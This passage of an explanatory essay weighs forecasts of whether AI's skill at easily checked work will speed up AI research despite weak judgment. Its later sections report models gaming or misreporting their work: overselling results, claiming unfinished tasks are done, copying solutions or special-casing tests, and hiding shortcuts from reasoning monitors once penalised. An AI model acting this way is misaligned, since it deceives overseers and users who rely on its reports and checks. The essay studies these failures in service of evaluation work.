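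Learning on the job is still limited, however. Patel gives the example of the coding company Cursor, whose autocomplete model gets more than 400 million requests a day but learns from them only which edits programmers accept. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that for the next few years companies will mostly release frequent updates that feel like continual learning, rather than models that learn from their own failures as people do.

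Patel's argument implies two predictions that people can check by 2028. First, computer use should improve quickly once AI can build faithful copies of popular applications for other models to practice on. If good copies appear and computer use stays poor, something else was holding it back. Second, agents trained only in simulators should remain bad at running real businesses. If several such agents ran them well, that would be strong evidence that the companies' bet was right.

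### Practice in an inaccurate simulation

One way around Patel's problem would be to simulate the people too. A model could practice selling to a million customers played by other models. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) explains why that practice might not help much with real customers.

Roboticists call the problem the sim-to-real gap. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, giving it years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Simulation works less well for hammering. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned purely by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. The founder of another robotics company told Lee's colleague that walking is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in simulating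 the forces involved can produce a technique that fails in reality.

Lee considers programming and mathematics similar to walking. Python follows the same rules in training as at work, and a proof that passes in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, will probably satisfy mathematicians too. Most other office work involves people, who are harder to simulate than objects like hammers. A model that practices on customers simulated by another language model may learn what persuades that model rather than what persuades people. More practice would then make it better at the wrong task, whereas Patel worries that it cannot get enough practice.

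Lee says that lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI, but that it doesn't seem close to transforming their professions the way it is transforming programming. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

The modest effects so far are weak evidence for his explanation. Lee notes that programming has not had mass unemployment either, even though its sim-to-real gap is small, so jobs can survive for other reasons. Many executives quoted in The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* say that workers outside software engineering will need time to learn to use the latest tools well. The effects may also vary within a profession. *The training crisis* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, warns that AI targets the work on which junior lawyers have traditionally learned their trade. Law firms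 could therefore need fewer trainees well before AI could replace a partner.

Companies can also avoid simulation. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that they can automate any job by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and training on the recordings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups have begun paying professionals to teach their jobs to AI. This is the imitation that Karpathy considers weaker, and Lee says that the equivalent in robotics is much slower and more expensive than simulation. A recording also doesn't show what would have happened if the professional had acted differently. But good imitation could be enough, because an AI doesn't need to surpass the best lawyers to replace ordinary ones. How long the lag lasts may depend largely on how much companies will pay for recordings.

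Lee's forecast is the easiest to check. It will be wrong if AI has transformed law, architecture or sales by the end of 2028 as much as it had transformed programming by 2026. His explanation could fail sooner, if models that had practiced only with simulated clients did as well with real ones.

### Capable but not dependable

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) applies even to tasks that models can already do. They expect AI's eventual effects to be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. But they think high-stakes use will arrive slowly, partly because it requires more than success on average.

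Their main evidence comes from tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran on 15 models released over 24 months. The models attempted each task five times, and the researchers reworded instructions and introduced faults into the tools. Accuracy rose sharply, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on a simulation of airline customer service and almost absent on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research and file-handling tasks. A program can check the results on both benchmarks, so models don't automatically become reliable even at checkable tasks.

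Some kinds of reliability improved. Recent models were noticeably better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer rules. But *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that GPT-5.5 still committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

In a 2026 conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without human supervision. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper* (2026), estimate that unreliability stops mattering in autonomous high-stakes work only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Their argument implies that in 2027 and 2028 hospitals and banks will mostly use general-purpose agents as assistants whose work a person approves.

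One weakness is that their reliability score can stay flat while an agent becomes much more useful. If an agent's success rate on a task, p, rises from 20% to 80%, it fails a quarter as often, but its consistency score, (2p − 1)², is 0.36 both before and after. The researchers intended to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but someone deciding whether to use an agent cares about both.

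They also acknowledge that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. Whether progress is then slow depends on how long each reduction takes. METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 and four-month doubling time used earlier, implies about 16 months for each. At a task length where models now succeed 90% of the time, they would reach 99.9% in about two and a half years and 99.999% in about five. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the success rates at which it fits well, and the curve covers mainly software tasks. Still, it suggests that models could reach 99.9% soon after 2028.

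Narayanan also argues that AI would spread slowly even if it were reliable. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades too. This part of the argument has little to do with whether anyone can check AI's work.

Amodei replied to such arguments in his interview with Patel, saying he expects adoption to take time but to be much faster than for earlier technologies. He pointed out that Anthropic's annual revenue grew roughly tenfold in both 2024 and 2025, to between $9 billion and $10 billion. Much of that growth could have come from assistants that people supervise, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to sell well. Patel called slow diffusion "cope" for things that models cannot do. He argued that companies hire people despite the trouble involved, so they would quickly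 hire an AI that could do the job. If he is right, companies could largely avoid the decades of reorganization once models learn on the job. Widespread unsupervised use in hospitals or banks by the end of 2028, without a rise in serious errors, would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

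## The case that verifiable work is enough for rapid change

AI could lack good judgment for years and still change the world quickly if skill at checkable work is enough to speed up AI research. The fullest statement of this view is *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt agrees that models have poor judgment, but he almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, partly because models had become so good at very large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check.

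### Months of programming work

The essay is about a narrow category of software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few, if any, ideas that aren't already on the internet. A typical example is writing a faster or more secure replacement for an existing program. The replacement is easy to test because the old program shows what it should do.

Greenblatt estimated that on March 1, 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon on such tasks of somewhere between a month and several years, if they could spend about as much as a human would cost. He put this at around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks and considered a ratio well above 100 plausible. He had expected a ratio of about 4. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Twenty times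 that is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and a hundred times is about seven months.

He expected much shorter horizons at higher success rates. For the end of 2026, he predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon "more like hours or days than months". METR's curve implies a much smaller drop. With the slope used earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of one working year would have a 90% horizon of about four weeks.

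Greenblatt says in a footnote that "success rate" might be a better term than "reliability" for these percentages, because most failures come from some tasks being harder for the model than others. So his argument is mainly about capability, and it depends on someone or something identifying the good programs.

### Why tests lengthen the horizon

The model works in a loop, writing a test suite or a set of benchmarks and then spending a very long time improving its program against them. A bad decision usually makes a test fail, and the model can then correct the mistake. Several models can write tests separately, so that one model's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project. The loop works best when tests take few resources to run and the model can improve the program a piece at a time. Greenblatt thinks it works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or on many computers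 acting at once.

He also thinks the loop makes time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and a simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of work, and its tests catch a share c of them. If a single uncaught mistake ruins the job, then:

50% horizon = ln 2 / (λ(1 − c))

If a model makes one mistake every ten hours and has no tests, its horizon is about 7 hours. If tests catch 90% of its mistakes, the horizon is 69 hours. Catching 95% doubles that to 139 hours, and catching 97.5% doubles it again, so each doubling takes half as many percentage points as the one before. If the tests caught every mistake, the model could finish a job of any length.

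But this calculation doesn't explain why the 90% figure is so low. If random mistakes were the only problem, the 90% horizon would be about 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, no matter how many mistakes the tests caught. Greenblatt expects a far larger difference, so the model must fail at some jobs for other reasons, such as a design flaw that its tests don't cover.

Greenblatt says he had underestimated how much an easy check helps when it is available both in training and during use. He suspects that performance drops from tasks a model can check itself to tasks only its developer can check, and drops much less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, Wei's and Karpathy's explanations are incomplete, because they focus on training, while much of the advantage of verifiable work comes from checks during use.

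### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt built a program that coordinates many AI agents and tried it on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents seemed to do 3 to 12 months of useful work. One project seemed to match or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code.

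These results are remarkable, but the agents didn't finish the projects. On the most favorable reading of Greenblatt's ranges, they did at most a third of the work. Greenblatt also spent an hour or two writing guidance, some of it reusable, and had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they stopped too early. He doesn't name the projects, so other people can't repeat the test.

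The agents did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This task was also easy and cheap to verify, so easy verification was not enough on its own. The task did not meet the other condition of Greenblatt's category, that the work needs few new ideas.

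He had more success with small, fairly well-specified AI safety projects, where the system could do work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. It often made up for poor choices by being extremely thorough, which meant doing a lot of low-value work.

### The evidence he counts against himself

Greenblatt reports that models have "quite bad" taste and judgment in many areas, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He suggests this may be because taste comes mostly from pretraining, which may progress two to three times more slowly than AI overall, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He doesn't think taste currently transfers well between fields, but he expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, which could help.

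He also estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Given his ratio of 20, they would be 40 to 60 times shorter than in his chosen category of big, easily checked programming jobs.

He says most AI research doesn't fall into that category, so he would expect mastery of that category alone to speed research up moderately before something else held it back. But he argues that the effect could be larger, because much progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. Engineers with unremarkable taste who worked extremely fast could therefore speed research up a great deal, and models might become like them after moderate improvements in taste. People would still supply ideas. He thought that, at the current rate, models were at least several years from matching the research taste of the best human experts.

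This is why his forecast is less dramatic than the essay's title. He gave about a 26% chance that by the end of 2028, AI will have automated AI research so fully that firing every human in it would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance that AI will reach a weaker milestone by the same date, at which a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median date for that milestone was early 2031.

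### Are these long tasks or many short ones?

A commenter on the essay argued that the models' success is weaker evidence about long tasks than it appears. The commenter proposed measuring how long each person would need to stay on a project if an unlimited number of people could take turns. Suppose the project is to rewrite an existing program that comes with tests. A newcomer can pick a failing test, look at the original program to see what should happen, write the missing part, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. A person with a few days could make steady progress this way. By this measure, the time horizon might be only a few days or a week, even if one programmer would need a year for the whole job.

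The commenter expected such a crowd to write messy code and make many mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover, which is roughly what AI systems do. If this explanation is right, models succeed at these projects largely because the work is easy to divide, and training against automatic checks matters less. Models should then do worse on checkable work that can't be split into small pieces. Greenblatt's AI research trial fits that prediction, though it is only one task.

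Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on the new measure. But he said such a horizon would matter much more than an ordinary one of the same length, because a model that could match a team whose members were each replaced after a week might speed up AI research a lot. He added that models may be especially good at working this way, because they can write notes for each other and quickly absorb a project's written records. The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but expected people to remain closely involved for longer.

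The disagreement is therefore mostly about which other work will follow. In software, work that is easy to check is often easy to divide too, because tests make it safer to pass half-finished work to a stranger. In research, work that is easy to check can still be hard to divide, because one person may need to understand the whole problem before choosing the next step.

### Cotra's revised forecast

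Cotra reached a similar view of large software projects in a different way. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March 5, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

The estimate behind her revision was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and had timed people on five of them. In six attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, but only four every time. Its capability on long tasks had therefore advanced much further than its reliability.

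Cotra also argues that longer human projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one bug, but a project that takes many person-months may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

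The word "consistently" is important. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If a model gets each piece right 90% of the time and nobody checks the pieces, it has about a 7% chance of getting all 25 right. At 99% per piece, the chance is 78%. Dividing the work therefore still requires reliability unless each piece has its own good check, as in the software projects where Greenblatt saw the best results.

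In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, but noted that models still seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

### How the forecasts have fared

By November 2026, Cotra's original forecast looked more accurate than her revision. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The tasks had changed since January, so the comparison is rough.

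Greenblatt's forecast of years to decades is harder to check, because METR's figure does not separately measure the category it covers. If his ratio of 20 still held, 27 hours would correspond to about three months of work. A full working year would require a ratio of about 75, which is within the range he considered plausible. He had also been too optimistic before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily verified programming. When that progress didn't come, he cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, then raised it again in 2026.

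His prediction that AI would progress faster in 2026 than in 2025 has done better. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

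Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor must increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

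These figures suggest that Greenblatt's 26% is out of date by his own standard. In the title of another post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he writes that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made employees four times as productive. Other forecasters have already revised their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%.

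The acceleration is roughly what one would expect if Greenblatt were right that poor judgment does not prevent fast progress. In the same month, Newsroom America reported that METR's employees had not found any AI-designed evaluation useful. But METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that judgment is improving twice as fast. It is also unclear what kind of help from AI produced the speed-up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) mentions both a stronger boost to coding than expected and better performance at research itself. Only the coding boost would mean that checkable work had been enough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

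## The case that the gap is closing or was never a single gap

Karpathy, Patel and Greenblatt disagree about what AI's poor judgment will lead to, but all three accept that its judgment lags well behind its coding. Some researchers think that AI's judgment is improving too and is just not yet good enough for people to find it useful. Others agree that AI's abilities are uneven but doubt that checkability is the cause, because easily checked tasks tend to have several other properties that help a model.

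### Progress below the useful level

Someone who rejects all of a model's research ideas may not notice whether the ideas were hopeless or nearly good enough. This could hide progress, as in the coding experiment mentioned earlier. A researcher at MATS, a training program for AI safety research, published that experiment in August 2026.

The task was to write code reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, which proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. In the experiment, the judge is a small neural network that has to identify a handwritten digit. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen only six and picks a winner. The debaters choose their pixels by searching ahead through possible moves, much as a chess program does.

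The MATS researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave 12 OpenAI models three attempts each:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on the digit classifier but soon wrote nonsense |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the classifier correctly, but did not train it on sparse pixels, made the debaters play at random, or made other conceptual mistakes |
| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the debate right |
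| GPT-4 Turbo | Left placeholders where the hardest code should have been |
| GPT-4o | Left placeholders or wrote a faulty search |
| o1 | Built a genuine search and debate in one attempt of three |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Wrote mostly correct code with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 (four models) | Substantially reproduced the experiment in most attempts, and in all three with GPT-5.6 |

A calculation shows how the number of requirements met could rise steadily from GPT-3.5 on while almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. If a model meets each requirement independently with probability q, it meets all 14 with probability q¹⁴. Raising q from 50% to 80% increases the average number met from 7 to about 11, but the chance of meeting all 14 is still only 4%. Raising q from 90% to 98% adds only about one more requirement on average, but it raises the chance of meeting all 14 from 23% to 75%.

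The experiment is good evidence that people can miss steady progress if they only notice finished work, but much weaker evidence about research taste. Irving and his colleagues had already chosen the question and designed the study, and the models may have seen the paper in training. The MATS researcher could write 14 requirements because the right answer was known, but nobody has a similar list for a good research question.

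Counting how many requirements an attempt meets can also make it look better than it is. One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the lying debater's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate. Code with only that mistake might meet nearly every requirement and still produce a worthless experiment. A research idea could likewise be almost right and still be worthless.

Graded tests of taste should show gains with each new model if taste is improving but not yet good enough to be useful, and no gains if it has stalled.

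### Anthropic's curve and Ord's doubts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), provides some of the few graded measurements. It argues that every ability the company can measure has followed the same upward curve, even "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. But an open-ended task can still be easy to verify, and here the engineer could see whether the jobs stopped crashing. The success rate also relies on another Claude model's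 judgment of which sessions succeeded.

A second test comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

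That gain is probably real, but with 129 cases it could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 25 percentage points. The test also favored the models by using moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold for Mythos Preview, it would choose better than researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

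Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing goals, but argues that taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The comparison is imperfect, because a reader can tell at once whether a joke has been explained correctly, while a research direction may take years to judge.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is more doubtful. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he distinguished programming, where people know what they want, from research where they don't yet know what change would solve the problem. He saw "not much evidence" that AI could do such research. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him, explains that for Ord much depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from hill climbing (small changes that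 each improve a score) or from rare creative ideas. Current models might manage the hill climbing, but Ord did not think they had shown they could produce an idea as original as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" as one of 14 common forecasting mistakes. If capabilities arrive separately, hard-to-verify skills could follow a different curve from coding and level off lower. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that writing quality has more or less leveled off because readers' preferences conflict. It predicts that research ability will level off too, because the range of possible experiments is too wide and the goal too broad.

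Early results cannot show where a curve will level off. Suppose two skills both start at 1% and at first roughly double every few months, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other 50%. On a standard S-shaped curve, they would reach 7.5% and 7.0% after three doubling periods, and 91% and 48% after ten. Anthropic concedes that its own curves may turn out to be S-shaped and that great research judgment may not come from more computing power and data, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

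It is unclear what "the same curve" means for such different measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse. In Anthropic's own figures, the odds of success on open-ended tasks rose about ninefold in six months, while the odds of beating a researcher's next step rose about 1.7-fold in five months. Judgment may be improving more slowly, or the two tests may not be comparable.

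Ord also suspects that models seem more capable than they are. According to Wiblin, he thinks they learn to give answers that users find convincing, and that newer answers may be vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. A Claude judge could also favor convincing answers over accurate ones. Anthropic's judge was probably less prone to this than most because it had access to how each session ended, but grades from people who had tried both suggestions would be better evidence.

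### Other explanations for uneven progress

The standard accounts of verifiability cover more than whether work can be checked. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's three conditions for practice, and only one of them, automatic reward, is about judging the result. Wei's condition of graded reward is partly about whether a model can improve in small steps. Neither Karpathy's list nor Wei's covers how familiar a task is or whether it needs a new idea.

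Snodin (2026), in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, defines more than 20 properties that might explain why models are so much better at some tasks than others. His list overlaps with explanations that other researchers have proposed, and the main ones make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Cheap feedback | A model does better on a task when it can check its score as often as it likes, even if the task is unfamiliar |
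| Ease of iteration | Among equally checkable tasks, models do worse when they have to abandon a partly working solution and start again |
| Ease of division | Models do well at work that many people could share, and badly at checkable work that requires understanding the whole problem |
| Closeness to training data | Models do well on familiar tasks that are hard to check, and badly on unfamiliar tasks that are easy to check |
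| Little need for new ideas | Models fail at tasks that need a new approach, even with a perfect checker |
| Developers' attention | Progress speeds up in a field after AI companies make it a priority, whether or not it is easy to check |
| Willingness to admit problems | Models do much better at hard-to-check work once they learn to report their mistakes, without gaining any new skill |

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that gaps in AI ability can come from training data. He notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still consistently lose at tic-tac-toe. Claude can also write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion without being very good at it. Anyone can see who won a game, so a lack of checkability does not explain these failures. Reed attributes them to models having read plenty of commentary on Dominion but few records of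 people playing it well. In programming, by contrast, models train on the work itself, because they read code.

Reed thinks most paid work resembles Dominion, with plenty of advice online and few records of people doing the job. He therefore expects models to improve mainly where companies use them in the real world and collect the results. He doubts that simulations can replace this, because nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose.

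These examples show that models are not automatically good at tasks people can check. They do not refute Wei, whose law is about how easily developers can train a model. A developer could quickly train a model to play tic-tac-toe well, because a program can play and score millions of games. Joke explanation supports Reed better, since models learned it largely from human writing, without a program to mark their answers.

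It is harder to judge whether models struggle with new ideas. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, treats the need for ideas as separate from checkability, and his agents did poorly on a research task that was easy to check but needed good ideas. But in mathematics, AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin reports that Ord found the result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. A lack of originality therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Ord questioned whether AI could decide which mathematical problems were worth solving.

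The effects of developers' attention and of checkability are hard to separate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI researchers solve the problems they focus on, and that laboratories often buy training data that looks almost identical to popular tests. Coding may be ahead partly because AI companies wanted it most. But they may also have chosen it because it was easy to check, in which case checkability speeds up progress partly by attracting their attention.

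Some of what looks like poor judgment may be a failure to admit problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also by Greenblatt, reports that models oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not. They do this mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, fall outside ordinary programming, or have results that a program cannot easily check. If so, models may be more capable than their work suggests but less reliable, since users cannot trust their reports. Checkability could still be the underlying cause, because training cannot easily penalize a problem that the checker misses.

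These explanations are hard to test because the same tasks tend to have several of the properties at once. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research because companies are trying hard to make it so, the work is fairly verifiable, and models can improve their results step by step. Finding security holes has a similar mix of advantages, since different agents can search different parts of a program and their findings are fairly easy to confirm. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project, but this success supports several explanations equally well.

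Snodin tried to separate the explanations statistically but found almost no signal. He guesses that, within software, models do best on tasks that resemble their training data and that they can solve by making small improvements. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* (2026) recommends recording several properties of each task, such as its cost, its value and how much help a person gave, instead of relying on how long the task takes a human. Some plausible measures are of little use. The prices clients paid for a set of freelance programming jobs, for example, had surprisingly little to do with how difficult the jobs were for AI.

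AI is also unlikely to master all hard-to-verify tasks at the same time. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that are dangerous to check. A company can train a trading model with pretend money and then real money, at a manageable risk. But researchers trying to make superintelligent AI safe cannot release an unsafe system to find out whether their method failed, and more money or time would not make that test safer.

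What AI companies should do next also depends on which explanation is right. If easily obtained feedback matters most, they can move into new fields by building better checkers, including the written rubrics that some already use in training. If familiarity matters most, they need records of real work, and AI will improve in one field at a time as companies collect them. If the main obstacle is a lack of new ideas, neither approach will help much with the research decisions that Ord has in mind.

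## Does passing an automatic check make work reliable?

People who disagree about AI's judgment mostly agree that AI has become dependable at coding and mathematics. Much of the evidence is that AI's work passes automatic checks, so the strength of that evidence depends on how much the checks miss.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed tests written by those programmers, which the model never saw, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read the code from 15 attempts and found that none of it was good enough for the project to accept without changes.

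Four of the 15 attempts passed all the tests. One of the four still got the main function wrong, three had poor documentation, and none included adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix the code that passed and 42 minutes across all 15 attempts, which works out to about 48 minutes for the code that failed. The code that passed therefore needed about 22 minutes less repair, a useful difference but much smaller than the words "pass" and "fail" suggest.

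Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and the people who estimated the repair times had not written the original code. The two projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and formatting.

A larger study avoided some of these problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, so METR scaled the models' results to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

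Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. Retrying until the tests pass would not improve the code that passes for a given task.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human programmers usually revise after feedback. With a few comments, the models might have fixed many of the changes. But someone would still have had to read the code to write those comments, so a manager could not have relied on the tests alone.

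It is unclear whether this gap is closing. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the leading models. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by December 2026.

Newer models still fall short in two tests of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving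 inference, the process of running a trained model.

### Reward hacking

Tests can miss faults by accident, but a model can also find a way around them. In several of METR's runs in August 2025, the agent found the human programmer's finished solution on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The agent could then pass the tests without solving the problem. METR excluded these runs because they did not show whether the model could do the work.

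A user might be happy with a copied solution, since the code works. Special-casing does more harm, because a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers cannot handle any other inputs. METR's agents could not special-case the tests because they never saw them. If a developer trained a model on tasks that allowed either copying or special-casing, training would reinforce the cheating along with the real solutions.

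Even careful evaluators find it hard to prevent reward hacking in advance. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that removed 15 of METR's original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. During each evaluation, METR also uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for suspicious runs, which several people then review.

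Evaluators have published few figures for how often models cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions "many cases" of cheating by GPT-5 but gives no rate. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

The same document shows why such counts may be too low. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning when it discussed taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who looked only for admissions in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the remaining shortcuts.

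### From 50% success to 80%

Even if a check were perfect, a model might pass it only some of the time. In 2025, METR found that models' 50% time horizons were five times as long as their 80% time horizons. GPT-5 showed a similar gap. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

The ratio may have grown since then. Wikipedia's *METR* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical error, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. If the 80% horizon did not change, the ratio would be about 11.

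One possible reason for a larger ratio is that a model has begun to solve some very long tasks but still fails a few short ones. Solving the long tasks raises its 50% horizon, and failing the short ones keeps its 80% horizon low.

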